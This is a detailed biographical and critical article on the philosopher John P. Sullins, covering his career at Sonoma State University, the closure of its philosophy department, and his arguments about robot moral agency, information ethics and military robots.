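# John P. Sullins: career and work in the philosophy of technology

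## Education, Sonoma State career and professional roles

John P. Sullins III is an American philosopher of technology and a professor of philosophy at Sonoma State University in Rohnert Park, California. He writes on the ethics of robots, artificial intelligence (AI) and computing, and his best-known work is the 2006 paper "When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?". A computer scientist at Youngstown State University in Ohio has the same name, and search results for the two men tend to be mixed together.

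Sullins works across four fields. Philosophy of technology is the study of what technologies are and how they shape knowledge, action and values. Information ethics is the ethics of creating, storing, sharing and using information, especially through computers. Robot ethics, or roboethics, is the study of the moral questions raised by designing, using and living with robots. Artificial life is research that models living systems, or tries to create them, in software, machines or biochemistry. Sullins started with artificial life and later moved towards robots.

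### Training

Sullins earned a bachelor's degree in aeronautical operations, with a minor in anthropology, from San José State University in 1989 and a master's in philosophy there in 1996. The dates come from his curriculum vitae, which is attached to a self-study of his department (Sullins, 2016, *Program Review for Philosophy Department*). His master's thesis was titled *Artificial Life: Life-form, Simulation or Simulacrum*. In a 2014 interview, the Society for the Philosophy of Information's *Member in spotlight*, he recalled training in the philosophy of technology under S.D.N. Cook and writing the thesis with Cook and Rudy Rucker, a mathematician and science fiction writer.

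Cook also hired him as a research assistant at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), the laboratory famous for its early work on personal computers. His CV dates the job from January 1996 to January 1997, which is almost certainly right. Later in 1997 he was a teaching assistant on the other side of the country, and he remembers the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith finishing *On the Origin of Objects*, published in 1996, at PARC. Sullins has also given other dates. In course handouts he put the job in the early 1990s, and in the interview he said it ended when the dot-com bubble did, which would be around 2000.

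In an undated biography for the technology advisory firm Constellation Research, Sullins traces his consulting for industry to his year at PARC. In the interview, he said he finds purely academic debates "tedious" and cares only about topics that will eventually lead to better-designed sciences and technologies.

Sullins did his doctorate at Binghamton University in New York, in a programme called Philosophy, Computers and Cognitive Science. He was drawn there partly by Rom Harré, an Oxford philosopher whose Binghamton students could spend a semester or two with him in England. Sullins took several of Harré's classes and did much work with the theoretical biologist David Sloan Wilson, but he never got to Oxford. By his account, mixing the disciplines led to "internecine warfare" among the faculty, and the arrangement collapsed before his turn came. He finished in 2002 with the dissertation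 *Beyond Our Biology: a Computational Study of Ethics and Morality*.

His CV and his faculty page, Sonoma State University's *John P. Sullins III*, both name Andrew Light, a philosopher who later directed the Center for Global Ethics at George Mason University, as his dissertation adviser. In the interview, Sullins does not mention Light and says he worked mostly with Eric Dietrich, for whom he had been a teaching assistant from 1997 to 1999. These accounts can both be true, since a student's formal adviser need not be the teacher he sees most. Sullins kept professional ties with both men. Light co-edited a 2008 volume that includes a chapter by Sullins, and Sullins and Dietrich wrote a 2021 book with others on philosophical objections to AI.

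### Sonoma State

Sullins's CV dates his arrival at Sonoma State to 2003, listing him as an adjunct at Binghamton until that year and as an assistant professor at Sonoma State from then on. PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, also gives 2003. Two other sources suggest later dates. In the 2014 interview, Sullins said he had been there for nine years, which implies 2005 but looks like a loose count from memory. A university notice of March 2023 credits him with nineteen years of teaching AI ethics, which implies 2004, but he could easily have begun teaching that subject in his second year.

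Sullins became an associate professor in 2009 and a full professor in 2014. He became chair of the department in autumn 2015 and still held that post in 2018, when he gave a plenary talk. Aarhus University's *John P. Sullins* is the speaker biography for that talk.

The department Sullins took over had rebuilt its curriculum in 2009 around applied questions, partly because most of its students did not plan to attend graduate school in philosophy and it feared losing them. He reported in the 2016 review that the number of majors then rose from 33 to 50. Over roughly the same years, the tenure-track staff fell from six to four, plus one colleague in partial retirement. The review called it "imperative" to hire more people.

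Sullins also sat on the campus committee that reviewed drone use, helped design a critical-thinking course for first-year science students, and worked with his colleague Joshua Glasgow on a guide for critical-thinking teachers. He directed a summer certificate programme for fencing masters, which drew students from abroad, and occasionally staged the sword fights in campus plays.

The department also houses the Center for Ethics, Law, and Society, a forum for public lectures on moral and legal problems. Glasgow and the dean set it up in 2012, and it held its first lecture in February 2013. The department's chair also chairs the center's advisory board, so Sullins would have taken that role in 2015. The faculty page gives his title as director of programming. Sonoma State University's *The Ethics, Law, and Society Forum* (2024) also lists him as a speaker, with talks on "beneficial AI", on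 the responsible use of generative AI, and (with the physicist Thomas Targett, in November 2024) on going to Mars.

### Teaching and the robotics lab

Sullins has taught logic, critical thinking, computer ethics, the philosophy of science and technology, and a course on the American pragmatist John Dewey. Under several of his syllabuses, students examine a technology first-hand before judging it. In autumn 2014 his philosophy of technology class studied Sonoma County's water. Each group chose a system, such as the campus drinking supply or waste-water disposal, visited it, and wrote a 15-to-20-page white paper on the values behind its design. Students in his online computer ethics course kept a log of their own use of digital media and wrote a statement of their professional ethics.

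Sullins's spring 2016 course, Philosophy and Robotics, included a robotics lab. He gave his reason in the syllabus: "There is no use critiquing something one does not actually understand". He assumed no programming skill. The class met twice a week, usually once to discuss a reading and once in the lab. Students first learned the basics, then made a robot do something, then made it do something smart, and then built what the syllabus calls a robot agent. The last two stages took two weeks each. Students then worked on group projects, which ended in a lab report and a white paper. Lab work counted for 30 per cent of the grade.

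Alongside this work, students read the opening chapters of Illah Nourbakhsh's book *Robot Futures* and an article on the maker movement, then Alan Turing's paper on machine intelligence in the second week. They later turned to the philosophical dispute over whether machines can have moral standing, reading Sullins's own essay on robots as moral agents in late March and Deborah Johnson's opposing essay a week later. By then they had programmed a robot themselves, so they could test both essays against a machine they understood.

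Sullins had developed this method before he joined Sonoma State. His paper "Building Simple Mechanical Minds", on using LEGO robots for research and teaching in philosophy, appeared in the journal *Metaphilosophy* in January 2002, the year he finished at Binghamton, and an edited volume reprinted it. His 2007 paper for a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence discussed bringing robot competitions into undergraduate philosophy courses. He did this in the 2016 class, whose calendar included the RoboGames (a robotics contest) and the county's LEGO Robotics Challenge, and he cancelled classes to make up for the time students spent at these events.

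Sullins's teaching received outside recognition on 7 March 2023, when he gave a demonstration at Stanford University's Embedded Ethics Conference, a meeting of about a hundred teachers who were trying to build AI ethics into general education or computer science courses. The organisers chose four teaching demonstrations, and the other three came from Harvard, Carnegie Mellon and the University of Florida, according to Sonoma State University's *Dr. John Sullins to present at the Embedded Ethics Conference, Stanford University* (2023). The selection is striking for a small philosophy department at a regional public university. It reflects fellow teachers' judgement of the course's design and does not measure what students learned.

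He also won a 2022–23 faculty fellowship from the California State University system, to which Sonoma State belongs, for his work in continuing education. Sonoma State University (2023) said that the fellowship provided $7,000 and that he would use the year to attend conferences, work with colleagues abroad and lead a workshop on the role of consciousness in artificial moral reasoning.

### The closure of the philosophy department

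On 22 January 2025 Sonoma State announced that it would close its philosophy department, along with art history, economics, geology, theatre and dance, and women and gender studies. The university expected a deficit of $23.9 million in 2025–26, which its interim president, Emily F. Cutrer, attributed mainly to a 38 per cent fall in enrolment since 2015. Sonoma State University's *SSU takes major steps to address $23.9-million deficit in 2025-26* lists 23 programmes to cut, including the philosophy BA, both physics degrees and the economics BA. The university also planned to eliminate its sports teams and notify about 46 faculty members, some of them tenured, that it would not renew their contracts.

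Seven of the athletes sued on 7 March. Their lawyers argued that the university should have consulted its Academic Senate, the professors' governing body, before ending any programme, according to CalMatters, a California news organisation. The Senate learned of the cuts on the day Cutrer made them public, and the student body president had ten minutes' warning. In April Judge Kenneth English of the Sonoma County Superior Court issued a temporary restraining order that stopped the academic cuts, but not the athletic ones, until a hearing set for 1 May. The university maintained that it had followed its own policies.

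The short reprieve ended on 9 May, when the court ruled that the university could go ahead with both sets of cuts, as Cutrer (2025) told the campus the next day in *Court Ruling*. Philosophy is now in a teach-out, in which enrolled students finish their degrees but the programme takes no new applicants.

Sullins made his case in the comments under *Philosophy Major and Department at Risk in Sonoma State Budget Bloodbath*, a report on Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers. He was partly answering Naomi Zack, a philosopher at Lehman College in New York, who had advised threatened departments to ally themselves with safer subjects such as computer science and to offer more applied courses. He replied that Sonoma State had already done that and that none of it had "moved the dial". Philosophy students chose among four concentrations, and he headed the one in science, technology and ethics.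 He had spent twenty years building its ties with computing, engineering and the natural sciences. He also taught professional ethics to science students and ran his robotics class in the campus makerspace.

From this he concluded that the university's real aim was to get rid of five tenured positions. He said that each of the five professors brought in three times what they cost because of the number of students they taught, and that a Defense Department project on AI ethics was paying three-quarters of his own salary. He asked the American Philosophical Association to look into the closure, which he saw as a fight for tenure across the state system.

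The 2016 review supports part of this, since the department had turned towards applied work and gained majors by doing so. Another commenter said it had graduated 86 majors in the past four years, more than some programmes that survived. The claim about motive is weaker. A university that is short of money has a reason to cut salaries whether or not it opposes tenure, so the choice of a department with five tenured professors fits Cutrer's explanation as well as Sullins's. If the department really earned three times what it cost, closing it made the deficit worse, which would undermine the official explanation. But Sullins gave no accounts to back the figure, and the January announcement has no figures for individual departments.

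As of late 2026, the evidence supports describing Sullins as a professor at Sonoma State, but not saying that the university laid him off or reinstated him. One source told Daily Nous that the entire philosophy faculty would lose their jobs in summer 2025, but some people across the university who had received notices stayed on, so the plan alone doesn't show that he lost his post. A year after the announcement, San Francisco State University's *Save the Date! Prof. John Sullins presents "Artificial Wisdom"* (2026), an invitation to a talk on 26 February 2026, described him as professor of philosophy at Sonoma State and programming director of its ethics centre. An item of 2 March in San Francisco State University's *News Listing*, the latest dated mention, gives the same affiliation. His faculty page, which carries the notice about the teach-out, still lists him as a professor with office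 hours on Tuesdays.

### Professional roles and honours

His longest-running post outside the university is as secretary and treasurer of the Society for Philosophy and Technology, an international scholarly association. He held both offices by 2016, and he wrote in the Constellation biography that he had been in the position for over 15 years. His connection with the society predates that role. One of his first publications, a 1997 paper on artificial life, appeared in the proceedings of the society's ninth conference.

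He has also worked for the IEEE, an international association of electrical and electronics engineers that writes technical standards. Sonoma State University lists three contributions. He co-wrote IEEE courses on ethics, AI and autonomous systems. He chaired the committee on affective computing (computing that detects, imitates or responds to emotion) for *Ethically Aligned Design*, the IEEE's guidance on the ethics of autonomous systems. He also co-chairs the working group on P7008, a standard for machines that nudge people's behaviour. The summary of his service in the 2016 review does not include any IEEE work, which suggests that he took on these roles later.

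Sullins's one well-documented editorial credit is as guest editor of the September 2011 issue of the journal *Philosophy and Technology*. PhilPeople lists his introduction to the issue, "Open Questions in Roboethics". He has also reviewed manuscripts for journals and publishers, and since 1998 he has written book reviews and conference reports for *Computers and Society*, a periodical of the Association for Computing Machinery.

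Sullins received his main honours in the same year, 2011. The International Association for Computing and Philosophy gave him its Herbert A. Simon Award for Outstanding Research in Computing and Philosophy, and in July he gave a keynote on the next steps in roboethics at the association's conference in Aarhus, Denmark. He was also a finalist for the World Technology Award for visionary research in ethics. The ceremony season was the autumn, although he has sometimes appeared to date the nomination to January 2011. Sonoma State University's *Robot Protector* lists him as one of five finalists in the ethics category and as a member of a health-care panel at the World Technology Network's summit in late October. The Simon Award is the more significant of the two, since he won it outright and it came from specialists in his own field.

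## From artificial life to robots as moral agents

Sullins's best-known claim is that a robot can be a moral agent without being a person. A moral agent can act in morally right or wrong ways and bear responsibility for its actions. He came to this claim from artificial life, where he had faced the similar question of when a machine that behaves as if it were alive counts as alive.

### Early work on life and ethics

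In *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Artificial Life*, Sullins (1997) examined the "strong" claim that a suitable program, running in a complex enough computer or robot, is literally alive. The weak claim is only that such programs help biologists study life. Kurt Gödel had proved that any consistent set of axioms that is rich enough for arithmetic and that a machine can list leaves some arithmetical truths unprovable. Philosophers had used this result to argue that no machine could match the human mind. Sullins asked whether a similar argument would show that no machine could be alive.

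Sullins built on the work of Steen Rasmussen, an artificial-life researcher who held that a simulated organism must have a world as real to it as ours is to us. To make such a world, a programmer would have to write a complete set of axioms for a physics that can sustain life. If mathematical objects exist independently of minds, as Gödel believed, then the truths of arithmetic are part of our world. No set of axioms captures all of those truths, so any simulated world would lack something that ours has, and by Rasmussen's standard nothing in it would be alive.

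This argument applies only to organisms that exist entirely inside a computer. A robot acts in the real world and does not need a simulated one, so Sullins concluded that Gödel's theorems do not rule out the strong claim for robots. He thought it might be possible, though not easy, to evolve living things from robots that could adapt and reproduce.

Sullins's case against living software is weak. Readers of his drafts objected that Gödel's theorems also hold in our world, so they cannot distinguish it from a simulation. Sullins replied that mathematics itself is complete and that only our attempts to mechanise it fall short. But he did not explain why an organism would need the truths that mechanised mathematics misses, and it is hard to see how a bacterium would use them. He suspected that another flaw in Rasmussen's argument was harder to repair. The argument was circular, because it relied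 on living observers to make the simulated world real but needed that world to be real for the observers to be alive.

A year later, in *Synthetic Biology*, Sullins defended artificial life against critics who thought it relied too heavily on computer simulation to be proper science. He argued that all science is partly synthetic and depends on technology.

Sullins turned to ethics in his 2002 dissertation. In its abstract, partly reproduced on PhilPeople, he holds that the study of morality requires evolutionary psychology and cognitive science. The standard objection is that this commits the naturalistic fallacy, the supposed mistake of deriving what people ought to do from facts about what they are like. Sullins argued that philosophers can misuse this charge. He also traced the debate over whether altruism is real or only apparent, since an animal that helps its relatives to its own detriment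 may just be spreading its genes. Four years later he considered the same question about robots' motives and decided that apparent motives were enough for moral agency.

*Ethics and Artificial Life* (Sullins, 2005) joins the two interests. Sullins distinguished "dry" artificial life, which researchers simulate on computers, from "wet" artificial life, which they make from biological material. He expected the wet kind to yield strong evidence that life is a set of computable functions that any medium could carry out. This fits his 1997 position better than it first appears to, because wet artificial life exists in the actual world. He also argued that even if artificial life proved to be only a modelling technique, researchers could still use it to model moral systems and create artificial moral agents.

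### Tools, guide dogs and persons

*When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?* (Sullins, 2006) begins with how we usually assign blame when technology causes harm. A user harms a victim with a tool, and we blame the user. If a robot is only a tool, its users and designers carry all the blame.

Sullins's counterexample is the guide dog. People have bred dogs for their own purposes for thousands of years, so if technology is the manipulation of nature to human ends, a domesticated dog is a technology. Yet we praise a good guide dog as well as its trainer. Sullins thinks the dog deserves this praise for two reasons. The less controversial one is that a thing that performs its function well shares the moral value of what it makes possible. The other is that a dog has wants and a welfare of its own, which give it a claim to rights and possibly "some meagre moral responsibilities". He concedes that no robot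 then or in the near future would have a mind as robust as a dog's, but he thinks some robots already had more in common with a guide dog than with a hammer.

The less controversial ground, that the dog performs its function well, isn't enough to support the argument, because a good hammer does too. The analogy has to rest on the dog's wants and welfare, and these are where robots resemble dogs least.

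Balogh criticizes the analogy on different grounds in *Probing Networked Agency*, a 2019 student essay from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Balogh argues that only the dog can share responsibility, because dogs have dispositions that existed before anyone trained them, whereas people engineer a robot's whole nature. As evidence, Balogh says that dogs of one breed behave alike however their owners raise them. But human breeders created the breeds, so this is poor evidence of a nature independent of people. Balogh anticipates this objection and replies that breeders must work with biological material they did not make. That is true, but it doesn't explain why the origin of a disposition should matter more than what the dog or robot can do with it. Balogh also considers the objection that some robots learn, and replies that their designers still set the conditions under which they do so.

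Balogh also fears that people would use the analogy to escape punishment, for instance by hijacking a spouse's self-driving car to commit murder and then blaming the car. Under Sullins's theory, the hijacker would be to blame, because a robot "temporarily behaving as" a remotely controlled machine is not a moral agent.

Sullins was most concerned by the objection that moral agents must be persons, which robots plainly are not. He denied that moral agency requires personhood, and set out his view against four existing positions.

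As Sullins reports it, Daniel Dennett held that a machine such as HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, could have a guilty state of mind, but that to be culpable it would also need beliefs about its own beliefs and desires about its own desires. Dennett thought no existing machine had these but saw no reason why a future one could not. Joseph Emile Nadeau counted an act as free only if strict logic produced it. On this view, human beings are not moral agents, and suitably programmed robots would be the first on Earth.

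Selmer Bringsjord denied that robots could ever be moral agents. *Ethical robots* (Bringsjord, 2008), which Sullins read in an earlier online version, uses the example of a laboratory robot named PERI. It could hold on to a globe, representing a good act, or drop it, representing a bad one. PERI's human-written program determined which it did. Its programmers could make PERI surprise them by adding a random factor, but its action would then be random, and PERI would still not have chosen it.

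Sullins replied that human beings are "programmed" too, since culture, education and brain chemistry produce our beliefs and desires. If programming rules out PERI, it also rules us out. He concluded that robust free will is a red herring. He later went further in *Artificial Moral Agency in Technoethics* (2009), arguing that traditional ideas of moral agency are too strict even for human agents.

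The reply works against anyone who thinks outside causes are enough to rule out agency, but not against someone who believes that people originate some of their choices, since that person will deny that upbringing settles what we do. PERI's programmers also wrote the rule for this very choice, whereas parents can only shape a child, who can grow up to reject what they taught. A reader could also accept the whole comparison and conclude that nobody is a moral agent.

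At most, the reply shows that programming does not disqualify a robot from being a moral agent. It does not show that any robot qualifies. PERI would fail by Sullins's own standards, because nobody needs to credit it with good or evil intentions to explain why it drops a globe. Sullins and Bringsjord agree that PERI is not a moral agent and disagree only about why.

Sullins builds on the position of Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, who proposed a "mind-less morality" that avoids disputes about free will and consciousness. Their main tool is the level of abstraction, the set of features an observer attends to when describing a system. An observer who attends only to the mechanical operations of a human body finds no agent, but at the level of everyday life the same observer finds a person making decisions. Floridi and Sanders count a system as an agent if, at the chosen level, it interacts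 with its surroundings, adapts to them and keeps some independence from them. If its actions cause harm beyond a certain threshold, we can call them morally bad.

### The three conditions

Sullins adds his own conditions, holding that a robot is a moral agent if, at a reasonable level of abstraction, it is significantly autonomous, its behaviour is intentional and it is in a position of responsibility.

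Sullins uses "autonomy" in the engineering sense, meaning that no other agent or user directly controls the machine. He doubts that even people have autonomy in a more radical sense. Autonomy in the engineering sense comes in degrees, because a machine that is better at achieving its goals has more agency. But bacteria, ecosystems and computer viruses also have it, so autonomy alone does not make something a moral agent. Sullins applies the same conditions to groups of machines that act together.

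A robot's behaviour is intentional if it looks deliberate and calculated, and is so complex that observers have to explain it in everyday psychological terms, as a predisposition or "intention" to do good or harm. The robot need not have anything that a philosopher of mind would accept as a real intention.

To meet the responsibility condition, a robot must fill a social role that carries duties, and its behaviour must make sense only if we assume that it has a responsibility to some other moral agent. In a hospital, for example, we would have to credit it with the "belief" that it has a duty to care for its patients. The role alone would not be enough, since a pacemaker also has a job on which someone's life depends, but we don't need to assume a sense of duty to explain its pulses.

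Sullins gives two reasons for accepting apparent intentions and beliefs as enough. First, we cannot prove that human beings have intentions in the strongest sense either, yet we treat them as moral agents. Second, agents need only be comparable at the level at which they interact. A robot's "beliefs" are sufficient if they guide it through the moral problems it meets, whether or not it is conscious.

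The point about proof is weaker than it looks. We have good evidence that other people have minds, since they have brains like ours and nobody designed them to seem thoughtful. If a company builds a robot to seem caring, its manner is weak evidence of a mind, because the robot would act that way with or without one. Sullins can reply that he is only describing the robot at the level at which people deal with it, not inferring a hidden mind. But his argument then depends heavily on which levels of description are reasonable, and he gives no rule for choosing among them.

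Deborah Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, rejects any level of abstraction that separates a machine's behaviour from the people who design and use it. She does not discuss Sullins, but this would rule out the levels he needs. On the traditional account of action that she adopts, mental states, including an "intending to act", must cause the behaviour. Two people can have the same beliefs and desires about a third, but only one picks up a gun and fires. The difference is the intending, which Johnson traces to human freedom. In her view, computers have only the intentionality that their designers and users give them.

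Her example is a landmine that kills a child many years after a battle. Neither the designers nor the soldiers intended that death, but their intentions explain why the mine was there and why it exploded. She extends this to a program that learns to break into computers. Its designer and user may not know exactly what it will do, but they are taking a risk, and the program is still not acting alone.

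Johnson and Sullins are closer than their conclusions suggest. Sullins describes moral agency as a web that includes programmers, builders, marketers and users, and he claims only that a robot can sometimes be a member too. He compares programmers to parents, who influence a child's decisions without being their only cause. Johnson is persuasive about the landmine, but her claim that computers can *never* be independent moral agents goes too far, because she also says that we have no way of knowing whether their indeterminism is or will be like ours. Simon (2020) answers Sullins in *The Nonexistent Moral Agency of Robots* and takes the same position as Johnson, arguing that robots lack intentionality and free will. That argument begs the question against Sullins unless moral agency requires both in the strict sense.

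Kenneth Einar Himma's objection is more serious because it concerns responsibility. In *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, Himma ties moral agency to accountability, which he thinks requires free choice and an understanding of right and wrong. Both plausibly presuppose consciousness. He argues that praise and punishment are rational responses only to beings that can feel emotions such as pride and shame. Himma does not name Sullins either. Sullins dismisses consciousness as one of several "philosophically dubious" things we attribute to human beings to make ourselves special, but doubts about consciousness do not answer the point about punishment. If a care robot neglects a patient, its owner can repair it or switch it off, as with any faulty machine. Sullins does not say what holding the robot itself responsible would add.

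### Four cases

The Predator drone is the simplest case. In 2006 Sullins classified it as a telerobot, a remotely controlled machine that makes few decisions of its own, and said that such machines are not moral agents. The drone's operator supplies its moral reasoning. He postponed discussing the worry that distance makes killing easier.

A robot vacuum is autonomous because its own program determines how it crosses a floor, but Sullins calls such decisions "not terribly interesting philosophically". He does not apply the other two conditions to it, though it would fail both. We can explain its route without supposing that it means well or ill, and it does not appear to recognise any duties. This agrees with his statement that autonomy alone does not make a simple robot a responsible moral agent.

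Sullins doesn't apply his three conditions to the guide dog either, but taken literally, they make it a moral agent. The dog isn't remotely controlled, its behaviour looks deliberate, and it fills a role in which a blind person relies on it. Trainers also teach guide dogs to disobey commands that would lead their owners into danger, which is hard to describe without mentioning something like a duty. Yet Sullins grants the dog only praise, rights and perhaps a few small responsibilities, much less than he says full moral agents have. Either the responsibility condition requires more understanding than its wording suggests, or he should have counted the dog as a full moral agent.

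Sullins designed the theory for the case of a future care robot. He argued that because a human nurse is a moral agent, a machine that carries out the same duties will be one too, if it is autonomous, behaves intentionally and has programming complex enough for it to understand its role in the health-care system's responsibility to the patient. He added that no such machine was yet available. He later came to think that machines only imitate care.

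Sullins argues that a robot with autonomy and intentionality but no real grasp of responsibility would still deserve moral consideration. We would not have to treat it as an equal, but we would need a good reason to destroy it or inhibit its actions. He supports this large claim mainly by analogy with animals, environments and corporations. Animals are a doubtful model, because the usual reason for sparing them is that they can suffer, and a robot could have autonomy and intentionality without feeling anything.

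His conclusion is also more generous than his treatment of the care robot. He writes that even the modest robots of 2006 are moral agents "of a sort" at some levels of abstraction. The most charitable reading is that he has a scale in mind, on which a robust moral agent appears autonomous from many points of view. He allows that robots at the far end might one day surpass most people in autonomy, clarity of intention and sense of responsibility, and so in moral status. He borrows the idea from his former teacher Eric Dietrich, who proposed that engineers copy the best of human nature and leave out the nasty tendencies that evolution gave us.

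### The revised text and later use

The essay exists in two easily confused versions. The original appeared in the *International Review of Information Ethics* in December 2006. Cambridge University Press published the revision, *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?* (2011), as a chapter of *Machine Ethics*, edited by Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson. The copy on PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, cites works from 2009 and has the same reference list as the chapter, so it is the revised version.

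The three conditions are the same in both versions. Most of the changes are small, but one softens the thesis. In 2006 Sullins wrote that the limits on programmers' responsibility left the robot as a possible location for moral agency, and in the revision he changed this to "a certain amount of" moral agency. He also cut the explicit statement that telerobots are not moral agents, but kept the rule that excludes them.

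The main addition to the revised *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?* is a reply to Ronald Arkin, who had written a report for the US Army Research Office on building ethical limits into lethal robots. Sullins quotes Arkin's complaint that the theory "unnecessarily complicates the issue of responsibility assignment for immoral actions". He answered that it would be a long time before we met machines that were our moral equals, but we must grant them that status as soon as they deserve it. Until then, he thought, we should treat police and military robots as we treat guard dogs. Most of the praise or blame belongs to the people who own and operate them, and the most important moral decision is whether to have them at all.

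This is a good answer for present-day machines, since a commander cannot use it to shift blame onto a robot. But Arkin's complaint still applies to the machines the theory is really about. Once a care robot qualifies as a moral agent, a court or hospital will need to know how much of the blame for a patient's death falls on the robot and how much on its makers, and Sullins offers no way to divide it.

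*Against Moral Deference* (Yang, 2026), an undergraduate essay, rejects the idea that machines could take any share of responsibility. It uses a classification of ethical machines from Sullins's later work but tests them against Aristotle's requirements for responsibility instead of the three conditions Sullins set in 2006. Yang also requires more of an artificial moral agent, which must choose its own ethical standards and act on its own judgement in new situations. Yang argues that such a machine could have the control over its actions that responsibility requires, but would lack moral perception, the ability to see what matters in a situation, because that depends partly on feelings such as fear, pity and shame. In 2006 Sullins would have accepted a robot that only behaved as though it saw what mattered, but Yang does not. Yang treats the machine's inability to bear responsibility as a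 reason for people to keep making moral judgements themselves.

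## Information technology, military robots and companion robots

Most of Sullins's applied work concerns machines that do not meet his conditions for moral agency. People remain responsible for what these machines do, so he asks what designers, buyers and users owe to everyone the machines affect.

### Information and moral values

His broadest treatment of this question is *Information Technology and Moral Values* (Sullins, 2012), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an online reference work whose authors revise their own articles. The entry first appeared on 12 June 2012, according to the encyclopedia's *New in this Archive* (2012), and Philosophie.ch's *John Sullins (sullins)* lists a version from 2018. The latest revision probably dates from summer 2026, because the entry is in the encyclopedia's *What's New in the Fall 2026 PDF Library* (2026) but not in its lists of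 changes for 23 March to 20 June (*New in this Archive*, 2026) or 17 August to 18 November (*What's New*, 2026). Parts of the text are much older, including a forecast of the number of social media users in 2021.

Sullins begins with the data a person leaves behind in a day, such as purchases, searches, routes and heart rate. If one party owns a natural resource, others have to do without it, but any number of people can hold the same digital file, and copying it costs almost nothing. Technical obstacles therefore no longer keep information from spreading, and Sullins thinks only appeals to morality or economic justice might stop it.

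Information technology products change too quickly to judge one by one, so Sullins sorts them by what they do with information. A book records it, a telephone communicates it, a library's catalogue system organises it, and a computer can do all three.

Sullins's main concern about recording information is consent. Websites record which pages a visitor reads and for how long. He compares this to someone following you around a library and writing down what you look at. Most people would find that hostile, but they barely notice it online. He grants that similar records can do a lot of good, for instance when a phone tracks its owner's blood pressure.

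In discussing the communication of information, Sullins sets out two theories of privacy without choosing between them. Alan Westin held that privacy means control over who sees your information. Herman Tavani and James Moor replied that nobody can control all the data their activities produce, and that people who concentrate on the part they can control will lose sight of the rest. They would have the companies that hold the data restrict access to it. Westin's theory doesn't help with data people don't know about, and Tavani and Moor's relies on firms that make their money from the data. Sullins also reports an argument by the philosopher Shannon Vallor that strengthens the objection to relying on those firms. She argues that users have to be transparent to companies that don't have to reveal their algorithms or who buys the data.

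Machines also act on the information they organise. Sullins retells a story from Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's book *Moral Machines*. One of the two arrived overseas on holiday and found that his bank's anti-theft program had blocked his credit card to protect him. The harm was small, but similar programs decide who gets a mortgage, and a program that analysed a person's friends and purchases could wrongly mark them as a potential terrorist. Companies usually keep these algorithms secret, so it is hard to check whether a prediction was reasonable.

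Sullins sees a paradox behind many of these problems. Users want information to be fast and free, but also secure and reliable. He calls these values "essentially impossible to reconcile", which is too strong, because free messaging apps encrypt private conversations by default and their users hardly notice. He is more convincing when he says that designers create moral systems "whether they know it or not", since whoever sets a program's defaults chooses the compromise between these values for everyone who uses it.

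Sullins's most contentious proposal in this area, made in 2010 with the computer scientist John Aycock, is that researchers should create malicious software. Anti-virus firms have to obtain a sample of a new virus, analyse it, write and test a way to detect it, and send out an update. Until then, attackers can act freely. Aycock and Sullins argued that defence alone was not enough, and that open research into how people make malware would help to fight it. Many computer scientists and information ethicists regard all malware as unethical. The delay is a good reason to study attacks before they happen, but a weaker reason to do so openly, because criminals can read the research too.

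Sullins is more hesitant about malware as a weapon of war. The Stuxnet virus damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges without any reported deaths, and he notes that a previous generation might have sent bombers. But he warns that such weapons could let states carry on a permanent low-level conflict and avoid the political compromises that peace requires.

### War at a distance

In 2006 Sullins postponed discussing the worry that distance makes killing easier. He returned to it in "Telerobotic Weapons Systems and the Ethical Conduct of War", published in an American Philosophical Association newsletter in spring 2009. Drone operators see their targets on a screen and are in no danger, which may make it easier to decide to harm someone. The same conditions could also make restraint easier, since operators who cannot be shot have no need to fire first. In the encyclopedia, Sullins cites this paper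 as an example of cautious acceptance, the view that automated warfare is tolerable if it improves conduct, for instance by reducing casualties or helping troops obey the laws of war.

"RoboWarfare: Can Robots Be More Ethical than Humans on the Battlefield?" followed in 2010. It opens with the lines from Matthew Arnold's "Dover Beach" about ignorant armies that clash by night, which Sullins's old teacher Cook had pointed out to him many years before. Sullins noted in the abstract on PhilPeople that the US military planned to have a third of its combat aircraft and ground vehicles under robotic control by 2015. He set out to test supporters' claim that such machines would make war more just.

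Its main advocate was Ronald Arkin, the Georgia Institute of Technology roboticist whose complaint about the theory of moral agency Sullins answered in 2011. In *Ethical robots in warfare*, Arkin (2009) argued that robots built without fear, anger, frustration or revenge would ultimately behave more humanely than soldiers under severe stress, though he called "ultimately" the key word. In another paper, he added that a robot could combine information from many sensors before firing, far faster than a person could. He also suggested that a robot in a mixed team could monitor the ethical behaviour of everyone on the battlefield, including the human soldiers. Arkin did not claim to have built such a machine. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2008), in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, reproduced the conclusion of Arkin's 117-page report, which describes the work as "very preliminary".

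Sullins tested the claim against what is known about how people behave in war, using a US Army mental-health survey of troops in Iraq that covered their battlefield ethics. He also looked at robots already in use. His sources included a report of a robot cannon that killed nine people and wounded 14 in 2007, and a Pakistani newspaper's count from April 2009, according to which 60 drone strikes had killed 14 al-Qaeda men and 687 civilians. One newspaper's count is poor evidence of an exact toll. Sullins also noted that some of the CIA's drone operators thought their missions were politically expedient but were damaging the effort against the Taliban.

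The drones show that a weapon can be precise and free of anger and still kill the wrong people if its commanders choose targets badly. They don't refute Arkin, because people were flying them and he was writing about autonomous robots. Arkin's robot would obey the laws of war in each engagement, but it would not decide whether the engagement should take place.

Peter Asaro and Noel Sharkey, two critics whom Sullins cites in the encyclopedia, are highly sceptical of ethical autonomous war, partly because of the risk to civilians and partly because leaders might declare war more readily if robots took most of the risks. The second concern is serious even if Arkin's engineering succeeds completely. If robots halved the number of civilians killed in each strike but governments ordered three times as many strikes, civilian deaths would rise by half.

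In "Killer Robots" (2007), which Sullins discusses in "RoboWarfare", Robert Sparrow argued that if a truly autonomous weapon committed a war crime, it would be unfair to blame the programmer or the commander, who did not control what it did, and senseless to punish the machine. He concluded that nobody should deploy such weapons. Sullins's comparison of military robots with guard dogs partly answers this argument, since an owner is responsible for keeping the dog even when it does something unexpected. But that makes the owner guilty of recklessness at most. Courts convict people of the gravest war crimes only if they meant to commit them or knew what they were doing, and Sparrow could fairly say that nobody in his example meets that standard.

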